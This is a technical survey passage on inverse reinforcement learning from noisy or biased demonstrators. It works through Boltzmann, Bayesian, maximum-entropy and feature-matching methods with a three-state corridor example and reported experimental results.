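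*Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* (Rickenbach, Lahr and Zeilinger, 2025) relaxes a different kind of constraint, the limits on what the demonstrator can do, such as a maximum steering rate. A driver who steers at the maximum rate might have steered faster if the car allowed it. An observer who overlooks the limit will mistake its effect for a preference for gentle steering.

The standard method gives each limit a multiplier, a number that measures how strongly the limit restricts the demonstrator. It sets the multiplier to zero unless the demonstrator is exactly at the limit. With continuous measurement noise, the chance that a recorded value falls exactly on a limit is zero, so the method sets every multiplier to zero and ignores the limits.

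Rickenbach and colleagues replaced each limit with a penalty for exceeding it, and then replaced that penalty with its average over the measurement noise. If μ is the average distance beyond the limit (negative when inside it) and σ is the spread of the noise in that direction, the averaged penalty is

σ p(μ/σ) + μ P(μ/σ),

where p and P are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal distribution. This function rises smoothly, so a value just short of the limit still counts as partly held back by it. The noise level determines the amount of smoothing, so nobody has to tune it.

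They tried the method on three simulated systems, with ten noisy recordings per experiment. The table gives the average error in the inferred weights, whose true values were between 3 and 10. "Truncation" is a simpler fix that treats any value beyond the limit as equal to the limit.

| System | Noise | Standard method | Truncation | Smoothed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass on a spring | 5% | 4.34 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
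| Mass on a spring | 10% | 4.12 | 1.08 | 1.34 |
| Inverted pendulum | 5% | 8.60 | 8.50 | 0.86 |
| Inverted pendulum | 10% | 8.60 | 8.59 | 1.70 |
| Simple car model | 5% | 373 | 3.19 | 0.25 |
| Simple car model | 10% | 435 | 66.7 | 0.64 |

Truncation was slightly better on the spring but almost useless on the pendulum, since it can't correct recordings that fall short of the limit. The demonstrations were optimal and only the recordings contained errors, which were Gaussian with a known spread. The results therefore don't show what would happen with a demonstrator who steers badly.

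### How much error a margin can absorb

Margins can also protect against errors in the observer's map. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how large the margins have to be. They call a problem β-strictly separable if some reward R*, whose absolute values add up to 1, satisfies

(P_a1(s) − P_a(s))(I − γP_a1)⁻¹R* ≥ β > 0

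for every state s and every alternative action a. The corridor meets this condition with β = 10/11, at the reward (−1/11, 0, 10/11).

Their program finds the reward with the smallest L1 norm for which every margin is at least 1. If no coefficient in the constraints is off by more than β/2, the demonstrator's policy is guaranteed to be optimal for the inferred reward under the true transition probabilities. With N states and k actions, that holds with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of samples is at least

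(64/(αβ²)) × [((N − 1)γ + 1)/(1 − γ)²]² × log(4Nk/δ),

where α is a lower bound on the chance of reaching any given state in one step from the start. For three states, two actions, γ = 0.9, δ = 5%, the corridor's β and the largest possible α, 1/3, the formula gives about 112 million. It is useful for showing how the requirement grows, particularly as β shrinks, but not for planning an experiment.

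In tests on small random problems with β around 0.003, the program succeeded in almost every trial once it had the prescribed number of samples. Ng and Russell's linear program did far worse on the same data, probably because it allows margins of zero, which even a tiny error in the estimated transitions can turn negative.

The bound covers only errors in the estimated transition probabilities. Komanduru and Honorio take the policy as known and optimal, and their margin constraints allow no slack. If left is recorded in state 2 of the corridor, only constant rewards satisfy the constraints, so no β exists and their program has no solution. If the error is in state 1 or state 3 instead, the problem is still strictly separable, and the program returns a wrong reward without warning.

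### Comparing totals

Abbeel and Ng drop the per-state constraints. They assume that the demonstrator is trying, though not necessarily succeeding, to maximise some weighted sum of known features. If a learner's list of feature totals is within a straight-line distance ε of the demonstrator's, their returns differ by at most ε for every set of weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. The observer therefore doesn't need to know which weights are right.

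The algorithm searches for such a learner:

1. Estimate the demonstrator's totals, μ_E, by averaging the discounted features over its trajectories. Pick any policy and compute its totals.
2. Find the weights w, of Euclidean length at most 1, under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the largest margin t.
3. If t is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, find the optimal policy for the reward w·φ, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

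When the algorithm stops, some mixture of the collected policies has totals within ε of μ_E. The learner can follow this mixture by picking one policy at random at the start and keeping it throughout, or a person can inspect the policies and choose one. With K features, the number of rounds grows at most as K/((1 − γ)²ε²), up to a logarithmic factor.

In the corridor, suppose the first policy always goes left, with totals (10, 0, 0). The weights that best separate it from the demonstrator are about (−0.74, 0.07, 0.67). The best policy under these weights goes to state 3 and stays there, which matches the demonstrator exactly, so the algorithm stops. Limiting the Euclidean length of the weight vector, instead of each weight separately, avoids the tie that occurred in Ng and Russell's third algorithm from the same starting point.

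Now suppose the demonstrator goes left in state 2 on 10% of visits. The demonstrator's totals become about (1.09, 0.98, 7.93), and the first set of weights barely changes. But always going right no longer matches the demonstrator exactly. If ε is below 0.11, the algorithm continues, and its next weights are (−0.34, 0.81, −0.47), which give state 2 the highest reward. The algorithm uses this reward only to find a policy that spends a little more time in state 2, so that the mixture can reproduce the demonstrator's occasional mistakes. As a description of the demonstrator's goal, the reward is badly wrong.

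The number of trajectories that suffices, with probability at least 1 − δ, is

m ≥ (2K/(ε(1 − γ))²) × log(2K/δ).

For three features, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.5 and δ = 5%, this is about 11,500. The figure doesn't depend on the number of states, so it would be the same for a task with three million states and three features.

Abbeel and Ng's experiments needed much less data. On a 128 × 128 grid with 64 features, a few trajectories from an optimal demonstrator were enough to come close to its performance, although they scored the best policy in the collection, and identifying that policy requires knowing the true reward. In a driving simulator, they demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each, and the algorithm reproduced all five. For a driver who kept to the middle lane and ignored other cars, it gave the middle lane a weight of 0.81 and collisions a weight of only 0.009. These weights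 fit the driver's behavior, though the theory guarantees nothing about the weights.

### Why a rare state counts for little

The effect of one state on the total follows from the performance-difference formula, which goes back to Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. For an old policy π and a new policy π′ with the same start,

return of π′ − return of π = (1/(1 − γ)) Σ_s d^π′(s) Σ_a π′(a|s) [Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s)].

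The term in square brackets is what the agent gains or loses by taking action a once in state s and then returning to the old policy. If the two policies differ in only one state, the terms for all other states are zero. The change in return is then the gain or loss in that state, multiplied by the new policy's occupancy there and divided by 1 − γ.

The formula uses the new policy's occupancy, which can be much larger than the old policy's if a wrong action keeps leading back to the same state. In state 2 of the corridor, for example, always going left raises the number of discounted visits from 0.9 to 4.74. But both policies behave identically until the agent first reaches the state, so the loss can't exceed the discounted chance of reaching it multiplied by the most the agent could lose from there.

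Suppose 99% of the demonstrator's runs start in state 3 and 1% start in state 1. If the demonstrator always goes left in state 2, it averages 0.047 discounted visits to that state and loses 1.71 per visit, for a total loss of 0.08 out of a possible 9.98. Ng and Russell's first algorithm ignores where runs start, so it would still return rewards of (0, 0, 0).

The same arithmetic limits what the observer can learn. Going left instead of right in state 2 moves the demonstrator's feature totals by a distance of only 0.1, so with a tolerance of 0.1, the algorithm can accept a learner that goes the wrong way. This hardly matters if the learner starts where the demonstrator did, but a learner that always starts in state 1 could lose its entire return of 8.1.

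This also explains why Abbeel and Ng's bound has no term for the number of states. Unlike a method that needs data from every state the demonstrator visits, feature matching can miss a very rare state and lose almost no return.

### Copying mistakes, or doing better

Matching totals also means matching the demonstrator's faults. Syed and Schapire point out in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* that Abbeel and Ng's guarantee makes the learner do almost as well as the demonstrator, but also not much better.

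Their alternative assumes that the observer knows the sign of each feature's weight. After flipping the features that are bad, all the weights are non-negative, and they sum to 1. The learner then chooses a policy, or mixture of policies, that solves

v* = max over π of min over w of [w·μ(π) − w·μ_E].

This is a game in which an opponent picks the weights that minimize the learner's reward relative to the demonstrator's. The learner can always score zero by copying the demonstrator, so the game's value, v*, is never negative. If some policy beats the demonstrator on every feature, v* is positive, and the learner is guaranteed to outperform the demonstrator by at least v* whatever the true weights are.

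Suppose a demonstrator starts in state 1 of the corridor and shuttles between states 1 and 2, and the observer knows that time in state 3 can't be bad and time in the other two states can't be good. A policy that always goes right spends 4.26 fewer discounted steps in state 1 than the demonstrator, 3.84 fewer in state 2 and 8.1 more in state 3. The learner can therefore beat the demonstrator by at least 3.84 under any allowed weights, whereas feature matching would have copied the shuttling.

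To solve the game, Syed and Schapire start with equal weights and repeatedly find the best policy for the current weights. After each round, they shift weight away from features on which that policy does better than the demonstrator and towards those on which it does worse. The number of rounds grows with log K, whereas Abbeel and Ng's bound grows with K log K.

Syed and Schapire tested a deliberately bad demonstrator in a driving simulator. It drove slowly, hit 2.23 cars per second and left the road 8 times per second. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm matched its speed, collision rate and off-road rate. Syed and Schapire's algorithm drove at medium speed without hitting anything or leaving the road. It produced the same results with no demonstrator, so the improvement evidently came from the assumed signs of the reward weights and not from the demonstrations.

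If the signs are wrong, the learner can get worse while appearing to improve. An observer who isn't sure of a sign can include both the feature and its negative. Doing this for every feature forces v* to zero, and the method goes back to mimicking the demonstrator.

Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, turned the game into a single linear program. Its variables are the learner's discounted visits x(s,a) to each state-action pair, which are its occupancies without the factor 1 − γ. The program maximises a number B, subject to two sets of constraints:

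- For each feature, the learner's total must exceed the demonstrator's by at least B.
- For each state, the visits must equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted flow from other visits.

Dividing x(s,a) by the total visits to s gives the probability of taking action a in s, so the result is one ordinary policy instead of a mixture. On a 128 × 128 grid, the program took 80 seconds, compared with 308 seconds for the fastest version of the iterative method.

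The two methods have the same guarantee but didn't perform equally well with weak demonstrators. Syed and colleagues built three drivers, each optimal for one feature and mediocre on the others, and scored the learned policies under 10,000 random weightings.

| What the driver was good at | Driver's return | Iterative method | Linear program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 8.25 | 9.83 | 8.84 |
| Avoiding collisions | 6.32 | 8.76 | 7.26 |
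| Staying on the road | 7.49 | 9.74 | 8.12 |

Several policies can share the best worst-case score, and the linear program may return any of them, including one that performs poorly under most weightings. The program also returns only a policy, so an observer doesn't learn from it what the demonstrator wants.

### When the totals are wrong

All these methods need the demonstrator's feature totals, which the observer usually has to estimate. *Bootstrapping Apprenticeship Learning* (Boularias and Chaib-Draa, 2010) showed that the learned policies are highly sensitive to errors in those estimates. A small sample may miss whole regions of the state space, especially when moves are partly random. Recordings also end, while the methods compute competing policies' totals over an endless task. If a recording of the corridor stops after ten steps, the demonstrator's measured total for state 3 drops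 from 8.1 to 4.6. Under the true reward, the demonstrator then seems to do much worse than a policy identical to its own.

Their remedy, bootstrapping, uses the known transition probabilities to fill in what the demonstrations don't cover. In maximum margin planning, it replaces the demonstrator's estimated return with the return of the best policy that takes the recorded action in every visited state. In unvisited states, that policy acts optimally under the current reward. In the linear program, bootstrapping replaces each feature's estimated total with the highest total that feature could have under any policy that takes the recorded actions.

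Both were tested on grids where 10% of moves failed, using ten 50-step demonstrations from an optimal demonstrator. The table shows the average reward per step. "Averaged" means the method estimated the totals directly from the trajectories, and "nearest neighbours" copies the majority action from the closest visited states.

| Grid | Features | Demonstrator | Max. margin, averaged | Max. margin, bootstrapped | Linear program, averaged | Linear program, bootstrapped | Nearest neighbours |
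|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 16 | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| 16 × 16 | 64 | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| 16 × 16 | 256 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| 24 × 24 | 64 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| 24 × 24 | 144 | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| 24 × 24 | 576 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.28 |

With plain averages, both methods earned almost no reward. Bootstrapping brought maximum margin planning up to or near the demonstrator's level in every case but the last, where each of the 576 cells had its own feature and the demonstrations gave no information about unvisited cells. Simple copying did just as well on these open grids, because neighbouring cells usually share the same best action. Copying did poorly on two simulated racetracks, where the best action often differs between neighbouring states.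 On the track with a fixed starting point, plain averages were good enough for maximum margin planning, since a few demonstrations covered most of the reachable states. Plain averages failed with random starting points, while the bootstrapped version was nearly optimal on both tracks.

In *Apprenticeship learning via soft local homomorphisms* (2010), Boularias and Chaib-Draa instead applied the demonstrator's actions to similar but unvisited parts of the environment, then computed the totals from the completed policy.

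Bootstrapping makes the problem nonconvex, so the search can stop at a solution that is only locally best. It also brings back the assumption that averaging had relaxed. For maximum margin planning, bootstrapping requires an optimal, deterministic demonstrator, and every comparison policy must take the recorded action whenever it enters a visited state. If the only recorded visit to state 2 of the corridor shows a slip to the left, bootstrapping assumes the demonstrator always goes left there, as Ng and Russell's first algorithm does.

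## Modelling the demonstrator's errors as probabilities

The observer can give every action a nonzero probability under every reward, rather than assuming the demonstrator always takes the recorded action. An action that is unlikely under some reward is then evidence against that reward but doesn't rule it out. The strength of that evidence depends on how the observer assumes the demonstrator makes mistakes.

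The most common rule is Boltzmann rationality. In state s, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator takes action a with probability

P(a|s,R) = exp(βQ*(s,a)) / Σ exp(βQ*(s,b)), summing over all actions b.

Q* is the Q-function of the best policy under the reward R, and β is the confidence parameter. At β = 0, the demonstrator chooses at random. As β grows, the demonstrator chooses the best action more often, and in the limit it becomes Ng and Russell's perfect demonstrator.

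The probability of each action depends only on differences in value. If the worse of two actions is worth Δ less than the better one, the demonstrator takes it with probability 1/(1 + exp(βΔ)), so small mistakes are common and large ones are rare. In the corridor, with the true reward (0, 0, 1) and β = 2, the probabilities are as follows.

| State | Value lost by going left | Chance of going left |
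|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 16.5% |
| 2 | 1.71 | 3.2% |
| 3 | 0.90 | 14.2% |

Under a constant reward, every chance is 50%.

### One slip, seen once or among ten

Suppose the observer has ten observations of each state. All of them show the demonstrator going right, except for one slip to the left in state 2. The likelihood of this record is the product of the 30 probabilities, and its logarithm under the true reward is

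10 ln 0.835 + 9 ln 0.968 + ln 0.032 + 10 ln 0.858 ≈ −7.1.

The slip alone contributes about −3.5 to the log-likelihood, or half the total. Under a constant reward the total is 30 ln 0.5 ≈ −20.8, so the record is about 900,000 times as likely under the true reward. In Ng and Russell's linear program, by contrast, an entry of "left" in state 2 ruled out all rewards except constant ones.

The reward (−0.41, −0.28, 1) fits slightly better than the true reward and has the highest log-likelihood, −6.6. Adding a constant to every state's reward doesn't change the fit. Under this best-fitting reward, the demonstrator should still always go right.

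Now suppose the observer has seen each state only once, and the one observation of state 2 is the slip. The likelihood under the true reward is 0.835 × 0.032 × 0.858 ≈ 0.023, while a constant reward gives 0.5³ = 0.125. No reward that depends only on the state has a higher likelihood than a constant one, whatever β is. The probabilistic model therefore gives the same useless answer as the linear program.

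So the protection comes from repetition. With two observations per state and one slip, the true reward and the constant one are practically tied. With three, the true reward is 5.6 times as likely. How much repetition the observer needs depends on β:

| Confidence parameter β | Log-likelihood of the true reward, ten observations per state | Observations per state needed to beat a constant reward |
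|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10.5 | 2 |
| 2 | −7.1 | 2 |
| 5 | −8.8 | 5 |
| 10 | −17.1 | 9 |
| 20 | −34.2 | 17 |

A constant reward scores −20.8 in every row, so at β = 20 it has the highest score even with ten observations per state. An observer who greatly overestimates the demonstrator's reliability again comes close to treating each action as a hard constraint.

The data can't fully determine β either, because β appears only multiplied by the reward. A demonstrator with β = 2 and reward (0, 0, 1) behaves exactly like one with β = 1 and reward (0, 0, 2).

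### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used this likelihood to compute a probability distribution over rewards. The observer starts with a prior distribution P(R), which describes how plausible each reward was before any demonstrations, and updates it by Bayes' rule:

P(R|data) ∝ P(data|R) × P(R).

The likelihood is a simple product because of the assumption that the demonstrator's policy doesn't change over time. A second assumption, that the demonstrator is trying to maximise its reward, rules out a demonstrator that is deliberately experimenting.

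If the observer considers only the true reward and a constant reward, and initially gives each a probability of 50%, the single-observation record lowers the probability of the true reward to 15%. The record with ten observations per state raises it from 50% to above 99.999%.

The prior can be uniform between two limits, or it can favour rewards near zero, as a Laplacian prior does. The Laplacian density falls exponentially with the absolute value of the reward, so its logarithm is an L1 penalty like the one in Ng and Russell's linear program. Ramachandran and Amir state that, for an optimal and fully specified policy, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior. They recommend the posterior mean instead, because the posterior often has several separate peaks and the highest may not be representative.

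The sum in the denominator of the Boltzmann formula changes with the reward, but Ramachandran and Amir's formula for the updated distribution absorbs it into an overall constant. Taken literally, their formula would score a reward by its total Q-value over the recorded actions. If no reward can exceed 1, the top score in the corridor would then go to a reward of 1 in every state. *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin, 2012) keeps the sum, as do the corridor calculations here.

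Computing the average reward exactly is impractical, so Ramachandran and Amir draw samples with an algorithm called PolicyWalk:

1. Pick a random reward from a fine grid of possible rewards and find its optimal policy.
2. Pick a neighbouring reward at random and check whether the policy is still optimal. If it isn't, update it, which usually takes only a few steps.
3. Move to the new reward if it is more probable. If it is less probable, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two.
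4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, then average the rewards visited.

To act on the result, a learner can plan with this average reward. The value of any fixed policy is linear in the reward, so the policy that is optimal for the average reward also has the highest expected value over the distribution.

"Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proves that its sampling is fast, taking a number of steps that grows roughly with the square of the number of states N. The proof assumes a uniform prior and rewards no larger than about 1/N. The paper argues that the limit on rewards is harmless because the rewards can be scaled up afterwards. But with β fixed, shrinking the rewards also makes the modelled demonstrator more random. Raising β to compensate would make the bound on the number of steps grow exponentially with N.

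Their experiments used random environments with between 10 and 1,000 states and two imperfect demonstrators. One learned by trial and error but stopped shortly before reaching the optimal policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. For both, the Bayesian estimates were closer to the true reward than those of Ng and Russell's algorithm, and the resulting policies lost less value.

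### States with noisy, perfect or no information

*Analysis of inverse reinforcement learning with perturbed demonstrations* (Melo, Lopes and Ferreira, 2010) distinguishes between states for which an observer has a noisy version of the policy, the optimal policy, or nothing.

A noisy policy can be the most informative of the three. If the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational with a known β, and the observer knows the exact probability π(a|s) of every action, the formula can be run backwards. The value lost by taking action a is

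C(s,a) = (1/β) ln[ π(best action|s) / π(a|s) ].

These losses are the penalties in the first section's formula for the feasible reward set. Once they are known, the formula gives the reward in closed form, with only the values V left to choose. In the corridor, we can recover the losses 0.81, 1.71 and 0.90 from the percentages in the first table. If the reward depends only on the state, these losses determine it up to an added constant. A perfect demonstrator's choices would show only that each loss is at least zero.

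Frequencies in real data can be far from the true probabilities. If the demonstrator slips once in ten observations of state 2, the estimated loss is (ln 9)/2 ≈ 1.10 instead of 1.71. Ten observations without a slip, as in states 1 and 3, give an infinite estimate if the observer works out each state separately. Fitting one reward to all three states, with a prior, avoids such extremes.

If the observer has no data for a state, that state contributes no factor to the likelihood. Ratia and colleagues show this by rewriting the log-likelihood as a sum that weights each state by its share of the recorded visits.

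Other states may still provide indirect evidence. Suppose the observer sees the demonstrator go right ten times each in states 2 and 3 and never sees it in state 1. With β = 2 and the rewards in states 2 and 3 held at 0 and 1, the likelihood varies with the reward in state 1 like this:

| Reward in state 1 | Likelihood relative to the true value, 0 |
|---|---|
| −1 | 1.31 |
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 |
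| 0.9 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.001 |

The demonstrator passed up state 1 ten times, so state 1 is unlikely to be as good as state 3. But the data barely distinguish a reward of −1 from one of 0.5, so the estimate depends on the prior. A uniform prior between −1 and 1 gives an average of about −0.2, while a prior that puts high probability on most rewards being zero gives an estimate near zero.

Shared features can also fill the gap. If a single weight sets the reward in both state 1 and state 2, whatever the observer learns about state 2 also applies to state 1. This helps if the states are alike but misleads if the demonstrator avoids state 1 for a reason the features leave out. Ramachandran and Amir tried a less strict version in adventure games, using a prior under which similar situations tend to have similar rewards. Their method recovered the rewards significantly better with this prior than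 with uniform or Gaussian priors.

### Maximum entropy

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assign probabilities to whole paths instead of single actions. They start from Abbeel and Ng's requirement that the learner match the demonstrator's average feature totals. Many distributions over paths meet that requirement, and some favour particular paths without support from the data. Ziebart and colleagues therefore choose the distribution with the highest entropy, which spreads probability as evenly as the requirement allows.

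If a path ζ has feature totals f(ζ) and the demonstrator's average is f_E, the problem is

maximise −Σ P(ζ) ln P(ζ), subject to Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) = f_E and Σ P(ζ) = 1.

To solve it, attach a multiplier to each constraint (θ to the feature totals, η to the total probability) and set the derivative with respect to each P(ζ) to zero. This gives −ln P(ζ) − 1 + θ·f(ζ) + η = 0, and therefore

P(ζ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ),

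where Z(θ) makes the probabilities sum to one. The multipliers θ act as reward weights. Two paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path e ≈ 2.7 times as likely.

The same weights also maximise the likelihood of the demonstrated paths. The slope of the log-likelihood is the demonstrator's feature totals minus the model's, so the fitting algorithm raises the weight of any feature whose total is too low under the model, and stops when the totals match. When the outcomes of moves are not random, the log-likelihood has no lower peaks where the algorithm could get stuck.

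A mistake only makes a path less likely. In the corridor with reward (0, 0, 1), a demonstrator who starts in state 1 and goes left once in state 2 lowers the discounted return by 1.54, so this path is e^−1.54 ≈ 0.21 times as likely as the path without the mistake.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. The road network had over 300,000 states, and 22 features described road types, speeds, lanes and turns. After discarding some trips, they fitted each model to a fifth of the rest and predicted the routes of the other 7,403.

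| Model | Share of route distance predicted correctly | Trips at least 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Boltzmann model, cheapest route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The gain over the Boltzmann model is statistically significant but small. The test is also weak evidence about very erratic behaviour, because Ziebart and colleagues first discarded about 30% of the trips for being too short, too roundabout or too noisy. The drivers' true reward is unknown, so the test could only measure how well each model predicted their routes.

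### Random transitions

The path formula works well when an action always has the same result. When outcomes are random, Ziebart and colleagues multiply each path's weight by the probability of the transitions along it. They describe this as an approximation that assumes randomness has a limited effect on behaviour.

The approximation can make a demonstrator seem risk-seeking. Suppose one action always earns 1, while another earns 0 or 2 with equal chance. Both earn 1 on average. The path formula gives the safe action a weight of e ≈ 2.72 and the gamble a weight of (1 + e²)/2 ≈ 4.19, so it predicts the gamble 61% of the time. This happens because the path that earns 2 has a large weight, and the model treats the demonstrator as if it could partly control which outcome occurs.

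The causal form corrects this. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey developed it in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010) for information that arrives step by step. "Causal" means that each action may depend only on what has already happened, as *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) explains. The entropy to maximise is the expected sum of −ln π(a|s) over the demonstrator's choices, which leaves out the randomness of the environment.

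The solution works backwards from the future. In a given state, choosing action a with probability π(a) yields Σ π(a)[Q(a) − ln π(a)], the expected value plus the entropy of the choice. The probabilities that maximise this are proportional to exp(Q(a)), and the maximum is ln Σ exp(Q(a)). Beliaev and Pedarsani write the result for endless discounted tasks as

Q_soft(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V_soft(s′),

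V_soft(s) = ln Σ exp(Q_soft(s,a)),

π(a|s) = exp(Q_soft(s,a) − V_soft(s)).

The safe action and the gamble now each have a probability of one half.

This has the same form as the Boltzmann model with β = 1 but uses different Q-values. Ramachandran and Amir use Q*, which assumes perfect behaviour after the current step. Q_soft assumes that the demonstrator keeps choosing at random, and gives extra value to states with many good options.

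Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference with three equally good routes between two points, two of which share their first stretch of road. The Boltzmann model splits the probability evenly at each junction, so the separate route gets 50% and the two that share a road get 25% each. Maximum entropy gives each route a third. On the way back the roads branch differently, so the Boltzmann probabilities change. Which model is better depends on whether real drivers choose a whole route or decide at each junction.

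The difference is negligible in the corridor. With the reward doubled to (0, 0, 2) in place of setting β = 2, the causal model also gives the record with one slip in 30 a log-likelihood of −7.1.

The choice of features matters more. The demonstrator from the previous section starts in state 1 and goes left on 10% of its visits to state 2. To reproduce those slips exactly, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm gave state 2 the highest reward. Causal maximum entropy with one feature per state gives rewards of (0.35, 0, 1), after shifting and rescaling. These rewards are slightly inaccurate, but an optimal learner using them always goes right instead of copying the slips.

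However, the fitted policy puts the errors in the wrong place. It goes left about 9% of the time in state 1 and only 0.1% in state 2. State totals don't show which action the demonstrator took in each state. A feature for every state-action pair would fix that.

### When mistakes do not follow the rule

Both models assume that mistakes that lose a lot of value are rare. But absent-minded slips and recording errors don't become less likely when they would lose more value. With β = 2, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator would take an action that loses 10 units of value about once in 500 million choices, so a single such action in the recorded data could outweigh a great deal of good data.

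One simple safeguard is to assume that a small share of actions are random. If 5% of actions are random and the demonstrator has two to choose from, each has a probability of at least 2.5%, however bad it is. *Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise* (Zheng, Liu and Ni, 2014) goes further and gives every recorded action its own unknown reliability. Its Laplacian prior fits data in which most actions are sound and a few are badly wrong.

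Zheng and colleagues' algorithm uses expectation maximisation, alternating between estimating how reliable each action is under the current reward and refitting the reward with those estimates. They report significantly more accurate results than earlier methods on synthetic data and real vehicle routes. The method can still discard correct actions that the reward features can't explain, because they look the same as errors.

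If the errors come from the recording equipment, the observer can model how often it is wrong. Suppose the equipment in the corridor reports the wrong direction 10% of the time. The probability of recording left in state 2 under the true reward is then 0.9 × 0.032 + 0.1 × 0.968 ≈ 0.125, four times as high as before. With one observation per state, the likelihood of the true reward rises from 0.023 to 0.076. That is still below 0.125, so modelling the equipment's errors helps, but the observer still needs repeated observations.

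Suresh and Doshi (2021), in *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise*, build such a recording model into Bayesian IRL. For each candidate reward, they add up the probabilities of the sequences of states and actions that could have produced the record, including steps the camera missed. Because these sequences include later states, a recorded action counts for less when it doesn't fit the state that follows.

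Suresh and Doshi tested the method on a robot that learned to sort onions from 12 recordings of a person doing it. The vision system was wrong about 30% of the time, and someone walking past hid an average of four steps per recording. The robot then sorted 50 artificial onions with the learned policy. For comparison, it did the same with a policy from an earlier maximum entropy method, which they had extended with the same recording model.

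| | Suresh and Doshi | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Blemished onions put in the bin | 23 | 16 |
| Good onions put in the bin | 2 | 10 |
| Blemished onions missed | 7 | 9 |
| Good onions left alone | 18 | 15 |

With the new method, 92% of the onions in the bin were blemished, compared with 62% with the earlier one. The robot caught 77% of the blemished onions with the new method and 64% with the earlier one. The comparison isn't exact because the two runs contained different numbers of blemished onions (30 and 25). The new method was also more than ten times as fast on this task.

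*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations* applies the same idea to maximum entropy IRL, for a robot that has to slip past a patrol it can partly hear and partly see. The algorithm alternates between estimating the patrol's likely movements and refitting the reward. Even with 5 states, 2 actions and 12 steps, there are 10¹² possible paths, so the algorithm samples them.

The learner got past the patrol in 7 of 10 physical runs. A simpler method, which picked the most likely state and action at each moment separately, succeeded in 4, and attacking at a random time succeeded once. The three-run gap between the two methods could be luck, but the full method also did better in simulations when the sound was noisy. When the sound was very clear, the simpler method succeeded more often. The full method and Suresh and Doshi's both require the observer to know in advance how often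 the sensors err, and in what way.

### Consistent bias

None of these models can detect a mistake the demonstrator makes every time. The short-sighted demonstrator from earlier, with a true reward of (0.5, 0, 1) and a discount factor of 0.4, always stays in state 1 and always goes right in the other two states. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9, β = 2 and rewards between −1 and 1 will find that (0.9, −1, 1) fits best, which makes state 1 seem almost as rewarding as state 3.

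Repeated observations now make the problem worse. After ten observations of each state, the record is about 25,000 times as likely under the wrong reward as under the true one. After twenty, the ratio is over 600 million.

Estimating β from the data doesn't help. Every recorded action is optimal under (0.9, −1, 1), so the likelihood keeps rising as β increases, and the observer concludes that the demonstrator never errs. Estimating a reliability for each action doesn't help either, because an error that occurs on every visit doesn't stand out. A prior that favours the true reward would delay the wrong conclusion, but enough data would overwhelm that prior unless it excluded the wrong reward.

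Beliaev and Pedarsani try to separate bias from preference by comparing demonstrators. In their method, IRLEED, demonstrator i acts on the reward weights θ + εᵢ, where θ is shared by everyone and εᵢ is that demonstrator's own bias. Its precision βᵢ plays the part of the confidence parameter. The algorithm compares each demonstrator's feature totals with those the model predicts and then makes three adjustments:

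- It changes εᵢ to bring the prediction closer to that demonstrator's totals.
- It changes θ according to the differences for all demonstrators, giving more weight to the precise ones.
- It lowers βᵢ if the model earns more than the demonstrator under the demonstrator's estimated reward, and raises it if the model earns less.

This is ordinary maximum entropy IRL when every εᵢ is zero and every βᵢ is one. Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that ordinary maximum entropy IRL, applied to pooled demonstrations, achieves exactly the demonstrators' average return under the true reward, because it matches their average feature totals.

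In grid experiments, IRLEED's policies did 30% better on average than those of maximum entropy IRL, with the largest gains when demonstrators were precise but inaccurate. In Lunar Lander with such demonstrators, IRLEED earned 1.30 times the best demonstrator's return, compared with 0.94 for the standard method it was built on. With a mix of recordings from a trained program and from people playing the video game Space Invaders, IRLEED scored 910 and the standard method scored 755. With the human recordings alone, both scored below 200.

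But the method can only detect biases that differ between demonstrators. Adding any set of weights to θ and subtracting the same set from every εᵢ doesn't change any demonstrator's total, θ + εᵢ, or any predicted action. Beliaev and Pedarsani therefore don't claim that IRLEED always recovers the true reward. In larger problems, they penalise large biases to stop the algorithm from explaining each demonstrator separately. This penalty favours moving any bias common to all the demonstrators into the shared reward.

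Their grid experiments avoided this problem by drawing each demonstrator's bias independently from a distribution with mean zero, so the biases tended to cancel out. Five short-sighted demonstrators in the corridor, however, would all stay in state 1, and IRLEED could not distinguish their shared bias from a preference. Such short-sightedness departs greatly from the assumed model, but theorems by Skalse and Abate show that even a small departure can mislead the observer.

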